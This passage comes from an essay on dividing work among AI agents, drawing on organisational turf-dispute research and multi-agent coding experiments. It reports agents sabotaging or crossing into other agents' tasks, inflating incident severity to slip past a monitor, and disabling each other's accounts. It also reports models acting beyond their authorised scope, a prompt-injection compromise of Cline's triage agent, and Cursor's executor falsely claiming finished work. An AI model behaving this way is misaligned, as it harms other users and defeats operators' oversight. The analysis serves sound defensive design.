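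The newer Claude models' refusals are encouraging, but the models cited harm or fairness in about 88% of them and who owned the incident in only about 28%. A model that avoids sabotage because sabotage is unkind might still cross a boundary when it expects to help, as the packer did. Kanchi also cautions that Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test.

Software can enforce role assignments regardless of why a model would break them. Kanchi added a monitor that checked each action against a list of which agent was responsible for which incident, and blocked any action on another agent's incident. In 40 runs per model, these crossings fell from 27 to 0 with Sonnet 4.5 and from 24 to 0 with DeepSeek. That result was guaranteed, because the monitor blocked exactly the actions that counted as crossings. The drop in missed deadlines, from 15 to 0 with Sonnet 4.5 and from 14 to 0 with DeepSeek,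 is more informative. Both agents also finished their work in every run.

An agent could still harm the other by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which pushed the other agent out of the queue without touching anything that belonged to it. Kanchi also tried a second safeguard, in which another model judged each action in advance, but it allowed such exaggerations too. In one run, the other agent missed its deadline as a result. Limiting what an agent may touch can't prevent this, because the agent needs to set the severity of its own incidents. The operator would have to check whether the stated severity is true.

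### Separate logins and what a shared one undoes

Three long-standing security practices can turn a role into an enforced limit. The first is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its work requires. For the company's three agents, it might look like this:

| Agent | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Support | customer records | contact details and case notes |
| Analytics | customer records | the score field |
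| Coding | a test copy of the database | the test copy |

These limits would have preserved the customer's corrected address, because the database would have rejected everything the analytics agent wrote except the score. But least privilege has no effect on the shared model quota, and it can't resolve a conflict over a field that two agents need to change.

A separate identity for each agent lets the company enforce such limits and see which agent did what. With separate logins, the company can suspend the analytics agent without stopping the other two, and the coding agent can change its password without interrupting the support agent.

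Separation of duties divides a risky action so that no single agent can complete it. For example, the coding agent might propose a change to the live customer table, which a person or another agent must approve. An approving agent that runs on the same model as the coding agent may well miss the same mistake, so a person or an agent that runs on a different model is a better check.

None of the three practices works if the agents share one login. The login must allow everything that the support, analytics and coding agents need, so each agent also gets the permissions of the other two. The log records every action under the same name, and the agent that proposes a change can also approve it.

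Giving agents separate logins doesn't help much if one login has administrator rights. The agent using it can give itself more access or disable the other accounts, as agents did in Anthropic's test.

Kanchi describes a real case involving Cline, an AI coding tool with millions of users. The project had an agent whose only task was to sort incoming problem reports, but it shared credentials with the system that published new versions. An attacker took control of the agent by planting instructions in text it would read, a technique called prompt injection, and this led to an unauthorised package being published. The agent did not drift from its role by itself, but credentials limited to sorting reports would have kept the attacker from using it to publish anything.

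Agents can also mistake access for permission even when no attacker is involved. Kanchi cites Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had reached real systems that were supposed to be inaccessible and acted on the false belief that "all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope".

Kanchi doubts that organisations can match permissions to every task, because assignments change too quickly. With a monitor like the one in the experiment, nobody has to rewrite the permissions, but someone still has to keep the monitor's list of assignments up to date. The experiment made this about as easy as possible by using two agents and a list that never changed.

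### What strict limits cost

An enforced limit would have kept the packer out of the picking area and left it idle. If picking takes 30 seconds per item and packing takes 10, the packer has nothing to do two thirds of the time. The company can accept this, run fewer packers, or let the packer pick when no picker needs the place. Letting the packer pick uses the spare time without causing a conflict, but the rule must then depend on the state of the warehouse as well as the agent's role.

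Limits can also block useful help. In a small demonstration, the model that Kanchi used as a judge refused an action that would have helped the other agent, because the action named that agent's incident. The company's support agent could face a similar problem if it noticed that a faulty score was triggering "please come back" offers to loyal customers. Under the access table above, it could read the score but not correct it, so the offers would keep going out unless it could report the error to someone.

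Some work goes undone because no role includes it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o four ambiguous or mistaken requests, such as a trip to "Springfield", a name that many American towns share. When the model worked alone, it asked for clarification or pointed out the mistake every time. When the same model worked in a chain of agents with fixed roles, such as a planner and several booking agents, no agent asked for clarification, and the planner picked a Springfield itself. The agents' prompts didn't tell them to ask, so each did its part and passed the error on.

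Separating what agents know creates similar gaps. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in workflows where each agent knew only its own department's rules. Violations clustered where data passed from one department to another. Their rate ranged from 13.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% with GPT-5.4-mini. The more cautious models also completed fewer tasks. In the company, the support agent might know that a customer's medical note is confidential, while the analytics agent sees only a column that helps predict which customers will leave.

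To close most of these gaps, agents need a way to hand a problem to someone else, not wider permissions. The support agent could flag the faulty score for the analytics agent to correct. The company could attach the confidentiality rule to the medical note, so that every agent that reads the note also reads the rule. If neither agent accepts responsibility for a problem, a person has to assign it.

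## Turf disputes between departments in firms

Firms have long divided work by role, and their departments still argue about where one role ends and the next begins. These disputes are mainly relevant to the fourth premise, that the boundaries between roles ensure no two agents have a claim to the same thing.

A turf dispute is a conflict about who has authority over a task, a market or a budget. Suppose the sales and service departments of a firm both want to handle contract renewals. They have a turf dispute if each manager thinks renewals belong to their own department. This can happen even when the managers get on well, and it can happen again between their successors. If the managers dislike each other, they have a personal conflict, which may end when one of them leaves. If they agree that service handles renewals but argue about whether to phone customers or write to them, they disagree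 about how to do the task.

According to *Content and process* (Gaba and Joseph, 2023), a review of research on conflict in organisations, departments come into conflict when they have to make a decision together but have different goals or see the situation differently. Sharing resources often forces them to decide together. Dividing work by role can reduce the number of joint decisions, but it also tends to give departments more distinct goals, so it could either increase or reduce conflict overall.

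### Different goals and time horizons

Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, compared ten American firms that made plastics, packaged foods or containers. They measured differentiation, which is how much departments differ in their goals, time horizons, formality and ways of dealing with people. They also used managers' ratings to measure integration, which is how well departments work together when they need to.

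In a plastics firm, production managers might plan in days and care about output and cost, while research chemists might spend years on a new material. If the chemists need the production line for a day to test their material, the two departments have a conflict, because production would lose a day's output and get no benefit that month. They have this conflict even though both are doing their jobs and nobody doubts that production runs the line or that research develops materials.

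The firms best able to adapt to change had very different departments that cooperated closely, according to a summary in *Hospital Organizational Structure and Information Processing* (Winasti, Berden and van Merode, 2023). This is hard to achieve because departments with little in common find it harder to cooperate. In the container industry, where conditions were stable, the successful firm's departments differed less from one another.

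Successful plastics firms relied on people or whole departments, called integrators, to bring the other departments to an agreement. Lawrence and Lorsch found that integrators were more effective when their influence came from knowledge rather than rank. It also helped if their goals and time horizons lay between those of the departments they dealt with.

Ten firms are a small sample, and success may have improved cooperation as well as resulted from it. A profitable plastics firm can more easily afford to lose a day's output, and its managers may rate their colleagues more kindly. Still, the study is evidence against relying on specialization alone, since even the successful firms needed people to coordinate their departments.

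Winasti and colleagues apply the idea of an integrator to a hospital where an emergency department sends patients to an intensive care unit and two wards. The integrator tracks how many beds are occupied in each unit and has the authority to decide where patients go when beds run short. Bed counts leave out most of what doctors know about each patient, but the integrator can collect the counts often enough to act on them. The hospital could also merge the two wards and train their nurses to work in both, which would make the wards less specialized and leave fewer decisions to negotiate between them.

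Winasti and colleagues compared such designs by calculating how much uncertainty each leaves for planners to resolve. They did not measure how often staff disagreed. An integrator can also slow everyone down. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found this when it gave an agent that role.

### Mandates that move

In a large company, a division's charter is the set of businesses it is responsible for. Galunic and Eisenhardt (1996), in *The Evolution of Intracorporate Domains*, studied how divisions lose parts of their charters. They collected data on ten divisions of one high-technology company for 18 months, interviewing more than 80 people and observing strategy meetings.

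How a division lost a business depended on how far its main business had developed:

- Divisions that were starting a new main business lost it through a combination of their own failure and competition from other divisions.
- Divisions whose main business was growing rapidly lost their side businesses so that they could concentrate on the main one.
- Divisions with a mature main business lost it when their skills and culture no longer suited the way the industry competed. These changes could be abrupt.

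The boundaries may have been clear at first. Suppose one division makes cameras and another makes phones. Their charters are distinct until phones have good cameras, and then both divisions have a reasonable claim to customers who want to take photographs. The fourth premise no longer holds, even though neither charter was badly written.

The study covers only one company in a fast-moving industry, so it doesn't show how often charters go out of date elsewhere. Competition between divisions there played a prominent part only in the loss of new businesses, so moving a boundary does not necessarily cause conflict. *Architectural innovation and modular corporate forms* (Galunic and Eisenhardt, 2001) describes divisions as combinations of skills and charters that a company can recombine as its markets change.

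### One budget for separate jobs

Departments can have completely separate jobs and still compete for money. Pfeffer and Salancik (1974) studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois over 13 years. Physics and Spanish, for example, did not overlap as teaching subjects, but both depended on the university's general funds.

The researchers measured each department's power by asking department heads to rate it and by counting its seats on major committees. More powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after the researchers allowed for workload, national rank and number of faculty. The more powerful a department was, the less its resources depended on its workload and on student demand for its courses.

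In a companion analysis, Salancik and Pfeffer found that power mattered most for resources that were both scarce and important to many departments. Department heads ranked graduate fellowships highest in both scarcity and importance. A department's representation on the university's research board correlated at 0.90 with its allocation of these fellowships, compared with 0.31 for summer faculty fellowships. Some of the difference may reflect the board's direct influence over graduate fellowships. Powerful departments also tended to bring in more outside grants, so part of their advantage may have been a reasonable reward for helping the university.

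*University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) compared department budgets in good and lean years at the University of Minnesota. In good years, a department's discretionary budget increase depended mainly on its previous budget and its workload. In the lean years from 1971 to 1974, the biggest advantage was having an outside advisory board, which Hills and Mahoney treated as a source of power. Committee seats did not help departments then, perhaps because the committees included in the study had no money to allocate. The two studies disagree about what makes a department powerful, but both suggest that power matters more when resources are scarce.

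Competing for a budget also takes time. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the term "influence costs" for the effort people put into swaying a decision and the losses from any bad decisions that result. Suppose two departments compete for a budget worth 2, and each spends time worth 0.5 on lobbying, the same amount that each agent bid for a shared resource. Together they use up time worth half the budget, and they end up with the equal shares they could have had without lobbying. That time is lost, whereas the agents' bids went to someone.

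Managers can also learn something useful from lobbying, since the head of an overworked department may be the only person who knows how overloaded it is. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that firms may still do better to limit managers' discretion, or how much managers listen to lobbying, even if some of this information is lost.

Making divisions more different may worsen budget decisions. In 2000, Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales published a study of diversified American firms between 1980 and 1993. Firms whose divisions had more varied investment opportunities misallocated more of their investment and had lower market values relative to comparable specialized firms. The researchers argued that this happens because headquarters can't fully control struggles between divisions. Later work by Toni Whited suggested that errors in measuring divisions' opportunities might account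 for such findings, which weakens this evidence.

### An experiment on sharing a project

Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2016), in *Turf Wars*, tested whether people would exclude a capable partner from a project to win more of the credit. Their experiment at Columbia University had 192 participants, who played in pairs.

One player in each pair, the originator, starts with authority over a project and can keep it, hand it over or share it. Players with authority then decide whether to work, which costs 220 points. A player who works adds output equal to their productivity, and each unit of output earns the pair 380 points. Some of these points go to both players equally, whoever did the work. The rest form a prize. An originator who keeps the project gets the whole prize, while an originator who shares it gets this fraction:

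(originator's output − partner's output + 1) / 2

The partner's productivity was always 0.95. The twelve treatments combined an originator's productivity of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95 with a prize worth 15%, 50%, 80% or 95% of the total reward. Participants played 60 rounds with changing partners and were paid for one randomly selected round.

If an originator with a productivity of 0.75 shares the project and both players work, their output is 1.7 and the originator gets 40% of the prize. The table shows what the players would earn after paying for their effort.

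| Prize as share of reward | Originator's choice | Originator earns | Both earn together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Keep | 36.5 | 65 |
| 80% | Share | 51.3 | 206 |
| 95% | Keep | 57.9 | 65 |
| 95% | Share | 41.6 | 206 |

Sharing a project always produces more than three times as much for the pair as keeping it. But when the prize is 95% of the reward, the originator gains about 16 points by keeping the project, while the partner loses about 157. Herrera and colleagues call this a turf war, in which the originator keeps a project that the pair would do better to share.

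The participants behaved much as the calculation suggests. Originators with a productivity of 0.75 kept the project 84% of the time when the prize was 95% of the reward, and at most 8% of the time when the prize was smaller. Less and more productive originators kept it no more than 9% of the time, whatever the size of the prize. The more productive ones could share the project and still expect half of the prize, and the less productive ones could not earn enough alone to cover the cost of working.

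In the experiment, pairs earned 31% of the maximum possible where the researchers predicted a turf war, compared with 89% where they predicted that both players would work. Pairs with an originator of moderate productivity produced less than pairs with a weaker originator, who usually let the partner work.

The players also needed a reason to work, so removing the competition would not have solved the problem. When the prize was only 15% of the reward, neither player gained by working, and pairs earned 19% of the maximum. The best results came from a prize large enough to encourage work but too small to make excluding the partner worthwhile.

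This experiment particularly challenges the fourth premise because nobody disputed the originator's authority. The partner needed access to a project that plainly belonged to someone else, so a clearer boundary would not have helped. The experiment doesn't show how much clear roles help in general, because the researchers never compared clear roles with unclear ones.

Herrera and colleagues describe a similar problem at the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The agency funded its regional offices' investigations based on their previous arrests. A heroin network might run from Mexico through Detroit to New York, giving six regions an interest in the case. Each region had a reason to keep its leads and informants to itself so it could claim the credit. The agency set up joint task forces, but regional offices were reluctant to lend their best staff.

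Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013) describe a similar interpretation of the US intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the FBI and the CIA did not share important leads because only one agency could expect to be rewarded for stopping an attack. Such cases make the experiment more believable, but they are weak evidence of how common these disputes are, because people usually write about them after something has gone wrong.

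### Where clear boundaries help

The best argument for specialization is that departments with less to decide together have fewer occasions to disagree. Gaba and Joseph explain that dividing a firm into self-contained units lets each manager focus on a small set of problems and keeps trouble in one unit from spreading to the others.

Gaba and Joseph describe a case at Motorola, the electronics company, in which two units worked on different technologies but competed for the same corporate resources and customers. Headquarters saw the newer technology as an opportunity, while one of the older units saw it as a threat. Conflict between the heads of the two units led the company to separate the units. Afterwards, each unit could concentrate on its own technology, and the older unit's managers paid more attention to products and customers they had neglected. The units still had similar markets,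 but Gaba and Joseph regard the remaining competition as constructive.

When PepsiCo owned the restaurant chains Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC, it ran them as separate divisions that competed with each other. Their managers rarely communicated because they were afraid of giving away trade secrets. Herrera and colleagues cite an estimate that the chains could have saved $100 million a year by coordinating such things as purchasing and property. After PepsiCo spun them off into one new company, the chains set up shared purchasing and information departments.

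Motorola's units could develop their technologies separately, but the restaurant chains could save money only by doing some things together. This fits Gaba and Joseph's condition that separating units reduces conflicts over coordination only if their tasks are modular, meaning that people can complete one without constantly depending on another. Separating people whose tasks depend on each other doesn't remove that dependence.

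Spare resources can also reduce conflict without changing anyone's role. If the plastics firm had a second production line, the chemists could test their material without stopping production. Gaba and Joseph note that such slack lets projects with different goals coexist. But slack costs money, and firms usually have the most slack when they are doing well, which may be when they need it least.

### Why some firms allow overlap

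A company may want two units to do the same job. Birkinshaw and Lingblad (2005), in *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm*, note that large organisations often have business units with competing products, or development groups working on the same technical problem. They distinguish two forms of overlap. In a "dynamic community", units' charters change frequently, and the overlap gives the company several options in an uncertain market. In "coexistence", charters stay fairly fixed, and units with related products serve different groups of customers while sharing some costs.

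Suppose a development group has a 50% chance of solving a technical problem. Adding a second group with the same chance raises the probability that at least one succeeds to 75%, if their successes are independent. The company pays for development twice, and one group's work may be wasted, but that could be worthwhile if the company would lose its market if neither group succeeded.

Identical AI agents would probably offer less of this benefit, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices. If both always succeeded or failed together, the second agent would add nothing to the 50%. Two agents that run on different models, or start from different approaches, would be more likely to help.

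Birkinshaw and Lingblad offer a theory about when each form of overlap should appear, but they don't establish how often overlap helps a firm. Gaba and Joseph also report evidence that overlapping charters increase the potential for competition within firms. Such competition can motivate people, but it can also make coordination harder and lead to disputes over resources. Overlap between AI agents, then, isn't always a mistake. An operator who wants two agents to attempt the same job should decide in advance how to choose between their results.

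### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents lack some of the usual motives for turf disputes because they have no careers to advance and no long-standing loyalty to a department. An operator can copy an agent or give it a different job without compensating it for lost status. Agents also don't normally need a prize to make them work, so an operator can reward joint results without facing the trade-off in Herrera and colleagues' experiment.

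Operators can recreate the problem through the rewards they choose. In Kanchi's release experiment, some agents sabotaged each other under competitive rewards. The two rewards always added up to 100 points, so the agents could not increase their combined reward by producing more together. This made the competition harsher than it was under even the largest prize at Columbia.

A narrow objective can have the same effect as departmental loyalty, even without rewards. Anthropic's agents, which had incompatible instructions for the same program, disabled each other's accounts even though they had no careers at stake.

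Agents' mandates can also go out of date faster than a division's charter, because a new instruction takes seconds to write and nobody may think to check it against the other agents' instructions. Suppose a company tells its coding agent to reduce the cost of the customer database, and the agent decides to delete records more than three years old. The analytics agent still has instructions to compare today's customers with those of five years ago. The two mandates did not overlap when the company wrote them, but now one agent wants to delete records that the other needs.

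Agents may fail to share information even when they aren't seeking credit. If the coding agent plans to delete the old records and has no instruction to notify anyone, the analytics agent may find out only when its comparison fails. Changing the rewards wouldn't fix this. The company would need to require agents to give notice of such changes, or have the database send notices automatically.

Influence costs would also work differently for agents. Lobbying for money takes a department head's time away from other work, which limits it somewhat. An agent can produce ten persuasive requests in a minute, so most of the burden falls on the arbiter that has to read them. Kanchi's experiment showed that an agent can also get priority by exaggerating how serious its incident is. An arbiter could protect itself by relying on figures that agents can't easily inflate, such as the number of customers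 waiting, much as the hospital's integrator relies on counts of occupied beds.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models arbitrate between conflicting claims. Each model played a chief executive who had to move money between business units after hearing from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who had different priorities and information. Five models each went through 13 scenarios once, and their decisions were scored using a fixed set of rules.

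In one scenario, a company had about eight months of cash left and a business unit with a rapidly growing market. The marketing chief wanted to move 20% to 25% of the company's resources to it. The finance chief warned that a large shift could trigger a review by lenders, and the technology chief said the unit could absorb only 6 percentage points until it had better infrastructure. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, following the marketing chief almost completely, and scored 54 out of 100. Dai and colleagues call this "single-advisor capture". Two models that moved only 6% or 7% scored 61 and 68. The models with the highest scores, 82 and 85, moved 14% and 12%.

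Those scores depend on the researchers' judgment of what makes a good compromise. The plan that moved 14% also appears to exceed the technology chief's limit, because it shifted money from two units into the growing one. A strict cap of 6 points would have prevented the capture but would also have ruled out a plan the researchers considered good.

The models were also small or old by current standards, so newer ones may well be better arbiters. More importantly, the advisers existed only as views that the researchers supplied in the prompt, and a single model weighed them all in one pass. Unlike the heads of real departments, these advisers could not withhold information, answer each other's arguments or learn which kinds of appeal had worked in earlier rounds.

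## Shared code and data

The fourth premise, that roles are divided so that no two agents have a claim to the same thing, is easiest to check in software. Version control, which programmers use to combine their changes, records who edited which line. Automated tests then show whether the combined program works, so researchers can distinguish a conflict between two agents from a mistake by one of them.

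### When two tasks are independent

Two tasks are independent if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. If task A reads the items in R_A and writes those in W_A, and task B reads R_B and writes W_B, the condition is

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅.

The items can be files, functions or database fields, and both agents may read the same one. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, applies this test to coding agents and warns that giving two tasks different names doesn't make them safe to run at the same time. In its example, one agent writes the file that defines an interface while another reads that file to write tests. The agents edit different files, but the tests may describe an old version of the interface.

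Suppose the company has two coding agents. One looks after refunds.py, which works out how much a customer should get back, and the other looks after payments.py, which sends the money. The refund code passes on amounts in dollars but the payment code expects cents, so a customer who is owed $20 receives 20 cents. Both agents see the bug report, and each repairs its own file:

- The refund agent multiplies every amount by 100 before passing it on.
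- The payment agent multiplies every amount by 100 when it arrives.

Either repair alone sends 2,000 cents, which is correct. Together they send 20 × 100 × 100 = 200,000 cents, or $2,000. Version control merges the two changes without a warning because they are in different files. The tasks fail the independence test because each agent had to read the other's file to learn which unit it used.

In *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 repaired neighbouring parts of a program. In 11 runs, their repairs passed a check individually but failed it when combined. Merging every repair solved none of these runs, and in one example the agents alternated between applying both repairs and applying neither. Merging only combinations that passed the check solved all 11.

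The independence test is strict. An agent that searches a whole codebase reads nearly every file, so its task fails the test when paired with almost any other. Many of these failures are harmless, such as when one agent corrects a comment in a file that another has skimmed. Roles are much less precise than the test because they rarely specify which files an agent will read. In UT Austin's example, the role "Fix the compiler" is too broad to divide any work.

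### Cursor's hundreds of agents

Cursor, the code-editor company, wanted a large group of agents to write a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin described the project in January 2026 in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and his longer post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, went through the designs in order.

Lin began with agents of equal status. They shared a file that listed who was doing what, and each agent was supposed to lock the file before updating it. Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three (the January post gives the figure as two or three), and they spent most of their time waiting.

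A single lock limits throughput. If each agent holds it for a third of each task, three agents are enough to keep it in constant use, and in a group of 20 the other 17 only lengthen the queue. Cursor's lock protected the task list, not the code, so agents working on unrelated parts of the browser still had to wait for one another.

Lin then replaced the lock with optimistic writes. Any agent could read the list at any time, but a write failed if the list had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the overhead, but the agents were still confused. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project made no progress for long periods.

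The next design gave the agents different roles. A planner set out the work, an executor was responsible for getting it done, workers carried out single tasks, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. Many of the coordination problems disappeared, but the system had to wait for its slowest worker and could not adjust the plan midway. Lin therefore let the executor do the planning too, and later dropped the judge. With so many jobs, the executor began to pause at random, write code itself, refuse to hand out more than a few tasks, and claim that it had finished when it had not.

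In the final design, a planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on a private copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested the task. Workers don't communicate with one another. An earlier version also had an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Lin removed it and let workers resolve merge conflicts themselves. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

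The roles mainly solved the problem of ownership, since somebody was now responsible for the hard tasks. Several conflicts over resources remained:

- Agents sometimes edited the same file or reworked the same code. Lin decided to tolerate this because preventing it would have made the system more complicated.
- Git, which manages versions, and Cargo, which builds programs, both use shared locks. These hardly matter to one programmer but cause delays when hundreds of agents use one machine.
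- Hundreds of agents compiling at once overloaded the disk. A later run, which reorganised the browser into many self-contained packages, spent far less time compiling and had several times the throughput.

Workers also left their tasks to fix problems elsewhere. When Lin required every commit to be error-free, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it and interfere with each other's changes. They worked better once Lin allowed a small, steady number of errors and left them for a final clean-up.

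Cursor's account can't show how much the roles achieved by themselves. Between the first design and the last, Lin changed the roles, how tasks were divided and how the code was isolated. The models and prompts also changed, and Lin ran no controlled comparison. A fairer test of roles would have given the equal agents private copies of the code and a better way to claim tasks.

### Sixteen agents and the Linux kernel

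Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic that used roughly that arrangement. Sixteen agents wrote a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. They had no planner and could not send each other messages. Each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, version control accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose again.

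Each task had its own lock, so an agent that claimed one task did not block agents that wanted another. This may be why locks worked better here than at Cursor, although Carlini published no throughput figures to compare. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

Dividing the work was easy while there were many failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. They then moved on to the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), which is one enormous program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

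Carlini solved this by changing the test. The new version compiled most kernel files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent could narrow the search for the bug by giving more of those files to GCC. If each agent tests a random tenth of the files, two agents will both test a particular file only 1% of the time, so they mostly find different bugs.

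Some pairs of files worked separately and failed together, like the two refund repairs, and finding them required another method that tested combinations.

Carlini gave some agents distinct roles, such as removing duplicated code, making the compiler faster or writing documentation. These roles don't necessarily keep agents out of the same files. An agent that removes duplicated code may need to edit any file in the project, so its work can overlap with every other agent's. The agents became able to work on the kernel in parallel because they had different files to test, which didn't require different roles.

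The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build a working version of Linux. The agents used almost $20,000 worth of model time. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks.

### Pairs of agents with separate features

Neither project compared its agents with a single agent doing the same work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) did, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents were each assigned one feature to add. They worked on private copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the results and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks.

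Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features. Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for agents that did not. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines successfully but failed because the agents never discussed the values their code would use.

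On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeeded independently, 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual decline was steeper, so agents in the larger groups probably interfered with each other more.

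*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and a setting closer to the company's, where different departments set up the agents. Each of the 155 tasks paired two requirements that separate developers could plausibly have requested. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code had to work through a common interface. In "contradictory" pairs, both agents had to change the same code, and their separate solutions could not simply be combined, but a single solution could satisfy both requirements.

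The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requirements on the 85 pairs where it was tested.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |

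Six other combinations of model and coding tool showed a similarly large drop when agents worked at the same time. When Opus 4.8 could check its work against the tests, a single agent solved 98% of the contradictory pairs, so lack of ability doesn't explain the drop. Two agents working at the same time, each with its own tests, solved only 38%.

Working in turn recovered most of the loss because the later agent could see the earlier agent's code, and it used about the same number of tokens. But in 23% of handovers on contradictory pairs, the later agent still overwrote much of the earlier agent's work. Taking turns would also be far too slow in a codebase with hundreds of agents.

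A clean merge was weak evidence that the changes would work together. In 53% of the complementary failures, the two sets of changes merged cleanly but had a mismatched name, argument or data format. Contradictory failures were easier to notice because the most common kind, in which each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination worked, nearly always produced a merge conflict.

Clear ownership of the disputed code seems to help. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's requirement and a way to talk, the agents named an owner for that code in 85% of conversations about contradictory requirements. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% of those without. The difference may partly reflect easier tasks, and in 15% of conversations one agent did everything while the other withdrew. But these agents divided the code itself, whereas their original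 jobs had left the same code to both of them.

Neither set of tasks shows how often such conflicts happen, because the researchers chose tasks that required coordination. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) looked for such conflicts in the history of Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. They took 417 pairs of real changes that touched a common file and had agents write both changes separately. Only one of 834 runs had a test that passed with each change alone but failed with both together. When they altered a function that an agent's new code relied on, 97% of runs failed in this way.

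The low figure from real changes probably understates the problem, because Xia and colleagues kept only pairs whose original versions merged cleanly. Django's developers had already reviewed those versions and may have made them compatible. Textual conflicts are common. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging more than 107,000 changes that coding agents had proposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found conflicts in 27.67% of them. It has no comparable figure for changes written by people.

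### Swarms that stayed out of each other's files

Agents can avoid most merge conflicts by not editing each other's files. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own machine, and the group had a forum and a shared repository. Anthropic measured how many of their pull requests (proposed changes) the agents merged and how much code they shared.

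For one agent and one file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's overall score is the average across files, weighted by the proportion of each file that the agent wrote. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. An agent that never edits a shared file scores 0.

In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Claude Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Both models merged a much smaller share in large groups than in small ones. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

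The newer agents had in effect specialized by file, which solved the problem of abandoned changes. But this did not produce a good game with any model, so a high merge rate does not prove that the merged changes worked well together.

Anthropic also compared three prompts. The first told agents only to form teams and cooperate, the second prescribed teams such as core programming, art direction and play testing, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive. Anthropic reports that the prompts made little difference and that the games were bad with all three. Of the experiments on shared code, this comes closest to changing only the roles. But the published figures for merging and code sharing are averages over the three prompts, so they don't show whether prescribed roles reduced conflict.

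Human developers separate their agents in a similar way. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 developers said they divided code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's work. One developer found that reconciling two overlapping pieces of work took longer than doing them one after the other would have.

The benefit of adding agents can outweigh the conflict between them. *Agensh* (2026) gave groups of agents six hours on each of five large programming tasks and let them organise themselves. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 28.78% with 128. On one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, it rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. The final eightfold increase in agents added about four percentage points.

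*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a smaller benefit. A main agent decided whether to delegate parts of a program to other agents working in the same folder. This raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On some hard tasks, the gain came mainly from more checking. With one model, adding a single sentence telling a lone agent to check more produced most of that gain.

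### Locks, optimistic writes, private copies and file ownership

Operators can protect shared code in four main ways, and none of them catches every conflict.

| Measure | How it works | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | An agent reserves an item before using it | Other agents wait | Deadlock, or an agent repeating finished work |
| Optimistic write | A write fails if the item has changed since the agent read it | The agent must redo work | A change to something else the agent read |
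| Private copy | Each agent edits its own version and merges later | Conflicts appear late | Changes that merge cleanly and fail together |
| File ownership | Each agent may edit only certain files | Agents must ask for changes elsewhere | A change to a file that another agent relies on |

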